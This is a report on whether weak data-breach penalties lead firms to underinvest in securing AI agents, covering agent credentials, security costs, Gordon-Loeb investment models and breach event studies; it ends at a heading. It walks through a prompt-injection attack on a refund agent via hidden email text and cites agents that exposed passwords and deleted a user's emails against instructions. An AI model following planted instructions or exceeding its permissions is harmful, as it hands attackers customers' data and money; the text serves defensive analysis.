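# Do weak breach penalties predict underinvestment in securing deployed AI agents?

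## AI agents that hold credentials, and the question about penalties

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts through software tools with little human supervision. Firms use agents to answer customers, write code, approve purchases and fix computer faults. Agents need credentials for this work, which are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let their holder act in a computer system. Anyone who gains control of an agent can use its credentials. The resulting harm falls partly on the deployer, the firm that uses the agent in its own business or service, and partly on customers, suppliers and other outsiders.

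How much a deployer spends on preventing this probably depends on how much of the harm it would bear itself. Agents are too new to have a long record of losses, so the nearest evidence comes from data breaches, in which a firm discloses information it should have kept confidential, or outsiders obtain it. Even if breached firms pay little, it doesn't necessarily follow that firms will spend too little on securing their agents, because that inference takes several steps and any of them can fail.

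### What an agent is, and what it holds

There is no single, generally accepted definition of an agent, according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's technology and media regulator. Most definitions share a core, though. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, a model provider (a company that supplies the AI model on which an agent runs), describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. For example, an agent asked to file the receipts from a business trip reads each photo, extracts the amount and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel charge as too high, the agent may offer to look up the company's policy before it tries again.

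Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, contrast agents with older automation such as trading bots and ad-buying platforms, whose designers fixed the goal and the permitted actions so tightly that an observer could mostly list in advance what the software would do. Nobody can write that list for an agent, yet somebody has to decide what access to grant before the agent starts. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards agency, posed this to the industry as an open question in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Their draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

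Credentials include API keys, access tokens and payment rights. An API key is a secret string that one program sends to another to show that it may use the other's services through an API (application programming interface), the interface a service provides for other software. An access token does a similar job but can grant narrower access. Under OAuth, the usual standard, an application gets limited access to an account without receiving the password. Payment rights may take the form of a stored card number or permission to make payments and refunds in a finance system. In each case, the receiving computer checks the credential but has no information about why the request was made.

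Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024. The first version had no built-in authorization system. Later versions added an optional one built on OAuth, and *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) reports that developers have applied it unevenly. How well a firm secures its agents' access therefore depends a good deal on voluntary choices.

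### An agent that reads email and issues refunds

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an agent to handle its customer-service inbox. The agent reads each message, looks up the order, writes a reply, and sends a refund if the complaint seems fair. It holds a token for the mailbox and keys for the order database and the payment processor. With these it can read every customer's name, address and correspondence, send mail from the shop's real email address, and move the shop's money.

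Three kinds of firm shape what this agent can do.

| Party | What it controls | In the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Which tools the agent gets, with what permissions, under whose supervision | The refund limit, the choice of mailbox, the staff who review cases |
| Tool vendor | How the tool checks requests, and how finely a customer can divide up access | Whether the payment processor offers a key that can refund but not pay out |
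| Model provider | How the model behaves, including its training to resist manipulation | How readily the model obeys a stranger's instructions |

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes roughly the same division but also includes users and the outside sites that agents visit. The shop cannot retrain the model, but it controls most of what determines how much damage an attack does. The Forum points out that the same attack may achieve little against an agent with narrow permissions but lead to large-scale data theft if the agent has broad access and stored credentials. Anthropic likewise tells customers that its safeguards are no guarantee and asks them to think carefully about the permissions they grant. The deployer's incentives therefore matter even when the weakness is in someone else's model.

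### How an attacker turns it

Suppose an attacker emails the shop, posing as an unhappy customer. Below the complaint, the attacker adds instructions in white text on a white background, where a clerk would not see them. They tell the agent to refund five recent orders to a new card and forward the last fifty customer messages to an outside address. The agent's model receives the shop's instructions and the email as one continuous text, so it may follow the hidden instructions as if the shop had written them. Hiding instructions in text that an agent will read and follow is called prompt injection. Criminals are already building tools for it, as Underhill reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

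Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Programmers learned to stop this almost completely by sending the commands and the form's contents separately, so that the database doesn't run the contents as commands. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no such separation, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training and filtering make an attack harder, but he thinks there is a good chance that there will never be a complete fix, and he advises firms to design for the case in which the attack succeeds.

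That may be slightly too pessimistic about whole systems, as opposed to models. The Frontier Model Forum describes a design called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into restricted program code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text from a stranger cannot silently take over the commands. Ordinary software around the model provides this guarantee. The Forum adds that such strict controls may, on their own, make the system too much less useful.

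An attacker who steals the payment key can send refund requests straight to the processor, bypassing the model and whatever it learned about suspicious emails. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, lists the usual weaknesses: firms leave keys unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or store them badly. Because the thief acts under a trusted identity, the records look normal and firms are slow to detect the attack. In one of the guidance's scenarios, which is similar to the furniture shop example, a support agent relies on a scheduling add-on from another company. An attacker breaks into the add-on and uses it to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

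A hijacked agent, then, is one that an attacker has made to act for him, through planted instructions or stolen credentials.

### What protection costs

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The shop could let the agent see only the order under discussion and send refunds only to the card used for the purchase. David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange, under which a model processing text from someone should have its privileges reduced to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only a stranger's privileges. This is safe, but it would make a refund agent close to useless. The Record, a security news outlet, noted that the rule's proponent conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

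The job itself combines three things that practitioners warn against giving one agent: private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside. The Frontier Model Forum relays the advice to withhold at least one of these in riskier uses and suggests, for instance, accepting mail only from trusted senders. A shop can't do that because its customers are strangers. It might instead split the work between one agent that reads the mail and fills in a fixed form and another that sees only the form and issues the refund. That takes more engineering, and some complaints will not fit the form.

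Short-lived tokens expire when a job ends, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. The shop needs a system to issue and withdraw them, and recurring tasks become more awkward to run. These tokens do little against malicious instructions planted in text the agent reads, because the agent still holds a valid token if it follows those instructions during a job.

Human approval can stop both a fraudulent refund and an honest mistake if the person is paying attention, but it costs wages and makes customers wait. Anthropic has found that people faced with repeated approval requests sometimes stop paying attention to them, and its coding product now lets users approve a whole plan at once. IMDA describes how the software firm Dayos decided what people should review when it put an agent in charge of its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone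 could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of tickets without an engineer, subject to an audit every two weeks. The firm still needs engineers for the rest. They sign off on the agent's proposed fix for another 30% of tickets and handle the remaining 10% without it. Replacing the old ticketing software saved the firm $121,000 a year in licences.

Logging doesn't prevent attacks by itself, but it shortens them and helps investigators afterwards. David C recommends recording all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will usually need several tries and the failed ones leave traces. However, the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents produce very large, repetitive logs that are hard to extract anything useful from. Storing the logs probably costs less than paying people to read the alerts.

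Much of what a firm gives up to secure an agent is therefore the agent's usefulness. The firm can neglect security without cutting any budget, by granting the agent wide access because narrow access is inconvenient.

### Three events that are easy to confuse

News about "AI agents and security" mixes together events with quite different causes.

A deployed agent is hijacked when an attacker plants instructions or steals credentials, as in the furniture shop.

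An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a file during a routine review, searched the computer's settings instead and exposed live passwords. Genasci Smith and colleagues mention a researcher whose agent deleted her emails after she told it to suggest deletions and wait.

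Finally, an attacker can use his own agent to break into other people's systems. The victim has no control over that agent's permissions, so it can only defend itself as it would against any intruder. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats this as a separate subject.

The question about penalties concerns hijacked agents, because the deployer decides how much to spend on protection and others may bear the losses if it spends too little. The question also covers accidents where the same protections apply. For example, narrow permissions would have kept the coding assistant away from the passwords, and an approval step enforced outside the model would have saved the emails. The question does not cover attackers' own agents.

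### Private loss, external loss and the inference

When the furniture shop's agent goes wrong, the private loss is the part of the harm that the shop bears, including refunds it cannot recover, repair work, lost customers, and any fines or compensation. The external loss is the part that others bear and the shop does not pay for, such as fraud against customers whose details leaked and the hours they spend dealing with it. The social loss is the sum of the two. Compensation turns external loss into private loss without changing the total. Underinvestment means spending less on security than the amount that would minimise the sum of that spending and the expected social loss. Spending here includes convenience given up for security.

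Whether a shop that bears only a small part of the harm underinvests in security depends on the price of protection, as some invented figures show. Suppose a hijacking costs the shop $100,000 and outsiders $300,000, and a package of tighter permissions and human review cuts the yearly chance of one from 10% to 2%. On average, the package saves the shop $8,000 a year, and saves the shop and outsiders together $32,000. If it costs $20,000 a year, the shop underinvests, because it has no financial reason to buy a package that is worth the money overall. If it costs $5,000 a year, the shop buys it out of self-interest, even though it bears only a quarter of the harm.

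The argument from weak breach penalties to underinvestment in agent security rests on three premises:

1. Breached firms bear little of the harm that their breaches cause.
2. Firms' security spending follows the harm that they bear.
3. Agents resemble past systems in both respects.

The premise that breached firms bear little of the harm is about the fraction they bear, but most of the available measurements cover only the amount they lose. If a firm's stock price barely moves after a breach, the firm may have pushed the harm onto others, or there may equally have been little harm. Telling these apart requires an estimate of what outsiders lost, which is much harder to get than a stock price.

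The standard economic account of how firms choose their security budgets rests on the premise that firms spend more when they bear more of the harm. But firms also buy security because a law, a large customer or an insurer demands it, and managers may overestimate or underestimate the risk. The premise also matters for policy, because if spending does not respond to losses, making firms pay more will not by itself make anyone safer.

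The resemblance between agents and older systems is the least certain of the three, because a firm could bear a larger or smaller share of the losses when an agent is compromised. A hijacked refund agent gives away the shop's own money, so the shop would bear a larger share than in a typical leak of customer records. But an agent that sends mail and signs contracts can do harm well beyond the firm's own systems, and it may be difficult to decide who should pay. Tang and Saadé find that existing law on agency, products and contracts gives only partial guidance when an agent acting under delegated authority causes damage. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that when several agents contribute to one bad payment, it may be unclear from the logs which component or design choice was at fault.

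Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if there are security measures worth paying for. If David C is right that prompt injection has no complete cure, another filter may reduce the risk only a little, and the cheapest way to reduce the social loss may be to withhold the payment key or not to use an agent for that job at all. The joint guidance similarly advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. By that standard, the furniture shop's mistake would be what it allowed the agent to do, which might not be visible in its security budget.

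## How a firm decides what to spend on security

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the standard mathematical model of how a firm's security spending depends on the harm it bears. The firm keeps adding protection as long as each extra dollar prevents at least a dollar of its own expected loss. In this model, a firm that bears only a tenth of the harm spends too little, but usually a good deal more than a tenth of what it would spend if it bore all the harm.

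### The Gordon-Loeb model

The firm has something to protect, such as a customer list. Without further spending, an attack on it succeeds with probability v, which Gordon and Loeb call its vulnerability. A successful attack costs the firm L. (Gordon and Loeb multiply L by the probability that an attack occurs, but for simplicity we assume that one attack is certain each year.) If the firm spends z dollars on extra security, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z,v).

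The firm's expected loss is vL before the spending and S(z,v)L afterwards. It gains the difference and pays z for it, so it chooses z to maximise

[v − S(z,v)]L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar reduces the probability of a breach by less than the one before, and that no finite budget brings it to zero. The firm should therefore spend until one more dollar cuts its expected loss by only one dollar. In symbols, −S′L = 1, where S′ is the slope of S as spending rises. If the first dollar cuts its expected loss by less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing. Otherwise, a larger L means more spending, whatever the exact shape of S.

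The firm here is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average outcomes. It already has some security, and z covers only additions to it.

### A worked example

One of the simplest curves Gordon and Loeb studied is S = v/(1+αz), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. If v = 0.2 and α = 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the attacker's chance of success from 20% to 10%, and halving it again takes another $200,000.

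The slope of this curve is −αv/(1+αz)². Setting αvL/(1+αz)² equal to 1 and solving for z gives the best spending:

z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

| Loss the firm counts (L) | Best spending | Remaining chance of success | Spending as a share of expected loss (vL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $0 | 20% | 0% |
| $2m | $100,000 | 10% | 25% |
| $5m | $216,000 | 6.3% | 22% |
| $50m | $900,000 | 2% | 9% |

Suppose a successful attack costs a retailer $5m and costs everyone affected, including the retailer, $50m in total. The retailer spends about $216,000 on security, but spending $900,000 would minimise the sum of security spending and the expected loss to everyone. The tenfold difference in losses produces only about a fourfold difference in spending because each further reduction in risk costs more than the last.

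The retailer's budget still achieves most of the possible reduction in loss. With no extra spending, the expected social loss is $10m a year. The retailer's choice brings the total, including what it spends, down to $3.4m, and the best possible budget would bring it down to $1.9m. But compared with that best budget, stopping at $216,000 saves the retailer about $470,000 a year on average and costs outsiders about $1.9m more.

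The fourfold figure depends on the size of the firm's private loss. At a private loss of $500,000, the first dollar of security saves exactly one dollar and every later dollar saves less, so the firm spends nothing. If the social loss is $5m, again ten times the private loss, the firm should spend $216,000. For very large losses with the same tenfold gap, the ratio of ideal to actual spending shrinks towards √10, or about 3.2.

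### The 37% ceiling and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is a ceiling on how much a firm should spend on security. They proved that for two families of curves, S = v/(1+αz)^β, with β at least 1, and S = v^(αz+1), the best spending is always below vL/e, about 37% of the expected loss. For the curve in the worked example, where β = 1, the ceiling is 25%, and the firm reaches it when the loss is $2m.

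Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, found more generally that the ceiling holds whenever S is log-convex, meaning that the logarithm of S falls at a constant or slowing rate as spending rises. Baryshnikov proved this independently, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022).

Lelarge's proof takes only a few lines. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangents. At the best spending, S has slope −1/L, so its logarithm has slope −1/(LS). Following that tangent back to zero spending, where the probability is v, gives

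ln v ≥ ln S + z/(LS)

If u is z/(LS), the ratio of spending to the remaining expected loss, then rearranging gives z/(vL) ≤ u·e^(−u). The right-hand side is never more than 1/e.

Log-convexity is a natural assumption if protections work independently. Suppose each one multiplies the attacker's chance of success by a fixed factor, and the firm buys those with the largest effect per dollar first. The logarithm of that chance then falls steeply at first and more gently as spending rises. Log-convexity can fail when protections work only in combination. For example, money spent on short-lived tokens achieves little until the firm also deals with a permanent key to the same account that sits in an unprotected file.

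Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every curve that meets their assumptions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. He considered a threat that a firm can remove completely for a price b. The breach probability S falls from v to zero as spending z rises to b, following S = v(1 − z/b)^k, and stays at zero beyond b. As k falls towards 2, the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb had ruled out complete protection, but Willemson showed that changing the curve at high spending levels meets this assumption without changing the best spending. When he also dropped the requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous, k could fall towards 1 and the best spending could approach 100%.

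In the extreme case, each dollar reduces risk by nearly the same amount until no risk is left. Taking the payment key away from an agent is a bit like this. The firm gives up some convenience to close one route to theft, which makes sense even if the lost convenience is worth almost as much as the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb warned that their result assumes no fixed costs.

So 37% is a poor test of whether a firm spends enough. It is an upper limit on optimal spending for some curves, and the optimum can be far lower. In the worked example, the social optimum is 9% of the expected social loss.

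Nobody knows which curve is realistic. Willemson (2010), in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found only remote evidence, from a Japanese study of email viruses by Tanaka and Matsuura. That study compared Gordon and Loeb's two families of curves and found that S = v^(αz+1) fitted better, but a third family might fit better still. With S = v^(αz+1) and otherwise the same numbers, the retailer would spend about $173,000 and the social optimum would be about $316,000, less than double that. The retailer spends too little under both curves, but the size of the gap depends so heavily on the curve that any estimate of it is close to guesswork.

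### What opens a gap between private and social spending

**External losses.** The retailer in the example ignores $45m of harm because others bear it. It stops spending on security when another dollar would save it only one dollar, even though that dollar would save ten in total across the retailer and everyone else. In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with Lucyshyn and Zhou, extended their model to include such external losses. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) also described this underinvestment as potentially rational for the firms.

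Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti (2014), in *Public disclosure of data breaches*, took their analysis from accident law, where a driver takes too little care if pedestrians bear part of the damage. In their model, the breached firm bears the cost of its own investigation, the damage to its reputation and anywhere from none to all of its customers' financial losses, depending on markets and regulation. Customers generally aren't compensated for their time and effort. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to estimate how large external losses are and how much of them courts make firms bear.

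Romanosky and colleagues also assume the firm can spend money after a breach. Some of that spending, such as paying for credit monitoring, helps customers. Hiring a marketing firm, however, may repair the company's reputation without helping anyone else. If repairing its reputation is cheap, the company loses less from a breach and has less reason to prevent one, even though the harm to customers stays the same.

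**Dependence on other firms' security.** Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, considered two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. Screening stops a bomb in a bag that the airline checks in itself, but not one in a bag transferred from the other airline. In their numerical example, an airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of a loss of 1,000 from its own bags. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 10% chance that a bomb arrives from there. Screening costs 185. Each airline then expects to pay:

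| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| It screens | 185 | 285 |
| It does not | 200 | 280 |

If the other airline screens, screening is the cheaper choice. If the other doesn't, screening costs more than it saves, because the airline pays 185 and remains exposed. Both airlines may therefore screen, or neither may. If neither does, each pays 280 instead of the 185 it would have paid if both had screened. An airline that doesn't screen might start if it could trust the other to do the same.

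If screening cost 250, each airline would do better without it whatever the other did, so trusting the other to screen would not be enough to make either one screen. Both would be better off if both screened, but that would require some outside payment or compulsion.

The trap at 185 depends on a second bomb doing no further damage. That assumption is reasonable for a plane and perhaps for a customer list that criminals already have. But if two thefts from a payment account do twice the damage of one, a firm's own protection saves it 200 whatever its neighbour does, so both firms buy it at 185. Even then, neither firm counts the risk it passes on. In a model of a large network, Lelarge found that investment is always below the social optimum and that, in some cases, a firm has less reason to protect itself as more of the others do.

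**Limited assets.** A firm cannot pay out more than it has. If a breach would bring the retailer $5m in claims and costs but it has only $2m, it spends $100,000 on security instead of $216,000. Raising its legal liability to $50m would not change that. Economists of law call such a firm judgment-proof, and Steven Shavell analysed its incentives in 1986. This underspending is likely to be worst among small firms whose agents can access large sums or many people's data.

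A careless shop would lose sales if customers who bear part of the harm moved to safer shops, but they can do that only if they can tell which shops are safe. In 2006 Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore applied George Akerlof's argument about used cars to security. Buyers who can't distinguish good products from bad ones won't pay extra for the good ones, so sellers have little reason to supply them. A deployer choosing among payment tools has the same difficulty, because it can compare prices much more easily than defences.

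### A model of the AI supply chain

Most of this theory predates AI agents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a single model provider that serves several competing firms. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then negotiates an access fee with the provider, adds its own safety training, and then decides how much to sell. Accidents cost the agencies money through fines or lost reputation, but in the basic version the provider pays nothing for them directly. The cost of accidents falls as training increases, following the same kind of curve as Gordon and Loeb's first family.

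Competition pushes the agencies to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, but their losses partly offset its gains. If there are at least three agencies and their services are close substitutes, they may even invest more than would maximise the sum of profits and consumers' benefits from the service.

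The provider also has a reason to invest, because it can charge more for a safer model. But the agencies bargain for part of the gain, so the provider may invest too little. Together the agencies would pay more for a safer model, but each negotiates alone. When the provider does invest more, the agencies cut back on their own training, but never by enough to reduce the combined total.

Tsoy also finds that safety doesn't change if a regulator merely divides existing liability between the provider and agencies, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees. New liability makes safety training more valuable but the whole business less profitable, and the second effect is larger if training can prevent only a little of the harm. Minimum safety standards never lower investment in the model, though strict ones may lead agencies not to use AI or drive the provider out of the market.

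Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers, which weakens the finding that competing firms may overinvest. An appendix adds this harm, and its formulas imply that competition makes an agency treat a dollar of its own accident costs as worth between one and two dollars. Agencies therefore underinvest if the preventable harm they leave uncompensated is at least as large as their own preventable cost and the harm that no training can remove is small. In the retailer example, the external loss is nine times the private loss.

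Tsoy assumes identical firms, perfect enforcement of regulation, and an AI model that doesn't let any firm drive out its rivals. The paper covers fairly minor errors that become rarer with more training data. It doesn't model attackers, who would look for whatever the training missed, or the choice of which credentials to give an agent. It also assumes that the agencies know how much the provider has invested before negotiations begin. If they didn't, the provider would find it harder to charge for safety and would probably have less incentive to invest in it. The paper is therefore more useful on how providers and deployers share costs than on hijacked agents.

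### Why a low penalty is not enough

Suppose two firms each lose $500,000 when an attack succeeds, have the same curve as in the worked example, and spend nothing on extra security. At the first firm, nobody else loses anything, so zero is the right amount. At the second, outsiders lose a further $4.5m, so the firm should spend $216,000. A researcher who measured only penalties and budgets would find the two firms identical.

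Romanosky and colleagues cite firms that claim "it costs more to secure the system than to suffer the breach". A firm that says this may be passing the harm to its customers, or it may be right. A large penalty also doesn't show that a firm invests enough. If a breach would cost a firm $50m and outsiders another $450m, the firm spends $900,000 on security, while the social optimum is about $3.1m.

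Low spending on a very vulnerable system can also be either underinvestment or a sound decision. With S = v^(αz+1), protection becomes extremely expensive as v approaches 1, and Gordon and Loeb give an example in which a firm facing a $400,000 loss should spend only if v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. This would matter for agents if prompt injection nearly always worked. Willemson objects that on this curve no spending helps once an attack is certain to succeed, which he thinks cannot be true of a real threat.

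Managers may also spend more than the penalty justifies, because they act on the loss they imagine rather than the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb note that security vendors emphasize huge potential losses, typically about ten times the expected losses. They add that risk-averse managers would spend more than the optimal amount in their model. A chief security officer who expects to be fired after a breach has another reason to ask for money, but their model excludes such conflicts with senior management.

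If the retailer's managers treated its $5m loss as $50m, they would spend $900,000. This would be the right amount if the social loss were $50m, but it would waste about $470,000 a year if nobody outside the retailer lost anything. Managers can also underestimate losses, and a frightened firm may buy protection against the last attack and neglect the next one. Gordon and Loeb called for research into how firms estimate their losses and the probability of an attack, since the model's predictions about spending depend on both.

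## How investors and customers react to a breach

In the Gordon-Loeb model, a firm's security spending depends on L, the amount a successful attack would cost it. When investors learn of a breach at a listed firm, they estimate something close to L, and they pay less for the shares if they expect repair bills, lawsuits, fines or lost sales. The average fall in price is usually 1% or less, and researchers disagree about whether it differs from chance. There is less evidence on customers, but it suggests that many stay.

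A fall in the share price already includes the repair bills and fines that investors expect, so adding those costs to the fall would count them twice.

### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price departs from its expected path around a piece of news. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025) use the standard method in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*. They use 250 trading days, ending 50 days before the news, to estimate how each share normally moves with the market, with the gap in returns between small and large firms, and with the gap in returns between firms whose shares are cheap and those whose shares are expensive relative to their accounting value. From this they calculate an expected return for each day around the news. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one, and the cumulative abnormal return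 is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

In an invented example that uses only the market as a benchmark, a retailer worth $10bn announces a breach on a Tuesday. Its share price normally moves by 1.2% for each 1% move in the market.

| Day | Market | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.8% | −0.2% |
| Tuesday | −1.0% | −1.2% | −2.4% | −1.2% |
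| Wednesday | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.8% | +0.2% |
| Total | −1.0% | −1.2% | −2.4% | −1.2% |

The shares fell by 2.4%, but a fall in the whole market accounts for half of that. The abnormal loss is the other 1.2%, or $120m for a company worth $10bn. The window includes Monday in case the news leaked and Wednesday in case some investors reacted late. Researchers average over many firms because a single firm's shares may have moved for unrelated reasons.

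*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) sets out the limits of this method. The method works only for listed firms, and only if no other important news falls within the window. It measures the cost that investors expect, which may differ from the actual cost. It also misses breaches that firms never announce. Disclosure laws have changed which breaches firms announce and how quickly, so samples from different periods aren't directly comparable.

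The share price may also have reflected some of the cost before the breach. If investors had seen a 20% chance of a breach that would cost 1% of the firm's value, news of it would lower the price by only about 0.8%.

### Why a weak result can look strong

Researchers judge whether an average could be due to chance by dividing it by its standard error, which is roughly how far the average would typically stray by luck alone. They call the result a t-statistic and, by convention, treat a value above about 2 or below about -2 as significant.

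Suppose 100 breached firms lose 1% on average over three days. In calm months, the three-day return of such a firm has a standard deviation of 4% around its expected value. The standard error is 4% divided by √100, or 0.4%, so the t-statistic is −2.5 and the loss looks statistically significant.

But share prices also move more than usual, in both directions, when there is news. If the typical deviation in the week of a breach is 6%, the standard error is 0.6% and the t-statistic shrinks to −1.7.

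The calculation also assumes that the 100 firms are independent. If several are technology firms that announced breaches in the same week, bad news for the sector will lower all their share prices together, and the sample will contain less information than 100 independent firms would. With an average correlation of r between n firms, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)r). When n is 100, even a correlation of 0.012 raises the standard error by almost half, which shrinks the t-statistic to −1.1.

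*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, applied both corrections to 167 incidents at 73 North American firms from 2012 to 2022. The average three-day return, before subtracting the expected effect of the market, was −0.89%, with a t-statistic of −1.95 before the corrections and −0.16 after them. Subtracting the market effect gives an average of −0.74% and a corrected t-statistic of −0.70.

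For 126 of the incidents, they also show the effect of each correction. With the market's effect removed, the t-statistic was −2.58 before either correction, −2.10 after the correction for correlation, and −1.23 after adding the correction for volatility. Most of the change came from the volatility correction, which makes the result more convincing because the correction for correlation may be too strict here. Its formula suits firms that share an event date, but these incidents took place over almost nine years.

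Breaches may still cost shareholders money. The estimated loss is about as large as in earlier studies, but the evidence that it isn't zero is weaker than it appeared in those studies.

### The range of results

*The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 63 studies, covering 20,936 announcements, that found an average cumulative abnormal return of −0.95%. Pooling reduces random error but can't remove biases that many of the studies share. For example, journals may have been more likely to publish papers that found a reaction.

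*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kim and colleagues, 2020) covers only outside attacks that exposed personal information, and uses announcement dates that were each checked by hand. *HACKED* (Akyildirim, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) uses a much larger international collection of news reports, which also includes privacy violations by the firms themselves. Two recent studies report larger losses. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) uses the filings that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required since 2023 from listed firms that have an incident a reasonable investor would consider important. *The Sustained Negative Impacts of Cyber Incidents on Shareholder Value* (Clare and Coggeshall, 2026) tracks share prices for more than a year.

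| Study | Sample | Period measured | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiya and colleagues | 165 attacks on US firms, 2005–2017 | 3 days | −0.84% |
| Maréchal and colleagues | 167 incidents, 2012–2022 | 3 days | −0.89% |
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 776 US news reports, 2012–2022 | 3 days | −0.30% |
| Akyildirim and colleagues | 1,716 international news events, 2011–2022 | Following day | −0.25% |
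| Block | 54 SEC filings, up to November 2025 | Day before to 5 trading days after | −3.07% |
| Clare and Coggeshall | 176 US incidents, 2022–2024 | About a year | −4.9% |

Other researchers find no lasting effect. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) cites Richardson, Smith and Watson, who in 2019 called the economic effect of breaches on many firms "much ado about nothing". It also cites work that found that share prices rose after a breach.

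### Why the results differ

In the sample of Kamiya and colleagues, share prices fell by 1.09% over three days at firms that had financial information stolen, such as card or social security numbers. They fell by 0.23% at firms that lost only other personal information, a drop that isn't statistically significant. The three-day difference between the two groups is significant only when the comparison allows for other differences between the firms.

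Maréchal and colleagues also highlight effects of −1.3% for data breaches and −5.2% for health-care incidents, but the evidence for both is weak. In the analysis that uses all 167 incidents, data breaches were the only one of eleven incident types to reach significance, at the 10% level. Chance alone would produce about one such result in eleven tests. The health-care effect isn't significant in the main results. With a different estimation method, it becomes positive, and data breaches at health-care firms show a fall of 7.1% instead.

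Minor incidents shouldn't appear in Block's sample, because firms have to file only if the incident is material. In that sample, shares in firms worth less than $2bn fell by 7.5% on average, while those in larger firms rose by 0.4%. This might explain why studies dominated by very large companies find so little effect. But Block didn't adjust returns for market movements, and the 54 filings came from only 36 companies, so they aren't all independent.

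A few breaches cause most of the losses. Kamiya and colleagues report a mean loss of $1.4bn and a median of $259m for the attacks in their sample that were followed by a fall in the share price. Akyildirim and colleagues recount that Equifax, a US credit-reporting agency, lost a third of its market value within two weeks of announcing in September 2017 that hackers had accessed data on about 143 million people. If one breach in a hundred causes a fall like that, such breaches add a third of a percentage point to the average loss. A sample of 167 incidents might easily contain three of them or none, so the average reflects the largest losses least reliably.

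Akyildirim and colleagues found that prices recovered in about two weeks. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found a fall of 0.39% over eleven days, but random price movements over a window that long were too large for the fall to be statistically significant.

Random movements are much larger over a year. If a firm's shares typically stray 40% from the market in a year, the standard error for 176 firms is about 3 percentage points, and Clare and Coggeshall's 4.9% would not be significant. They report no significance test and don't adjust for risk. Because their price data end in December 2024, the one-year figure can include only incidents from roughly the first two years of their three-year period. They work for the ISS group, which sells cyber-risk scores. Other one-year estimates range from −3.5%, cited by Maréchal and colleagues, to between −15% and −18%, cited in *The Economic Impact of DeFi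 Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)*. These estimates are too far apart to say with confidence how much a breach costs shareholders in the long run.

Michel, Oded and Shaked (2020), in *Do security breaches matter?*, found that share prices tended to fall before the media reported a breach, probably because the information had leaked. Prices then rose after the report, often by more than they had fallen. A study that measured returns only from the day of the report would miss the fall and show a gain. Maréchal and colleagues found that prices rose instead in the days before the incident. They suggest this is because their sample contains many technology firms, which were growing quickly at the time. Firms can also partly choose when to announce a breach, and announcing it on a day full of other news may reduce the reaction.

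Based on these studies, the best estimate for an ordinary breach at a large listed firm is a fall in share price of between zero and 1%. The fall is probably closer to 1% if financial data were stolen, and there is a small chance of a far larger loss.

### What a fall of 1% amounts to

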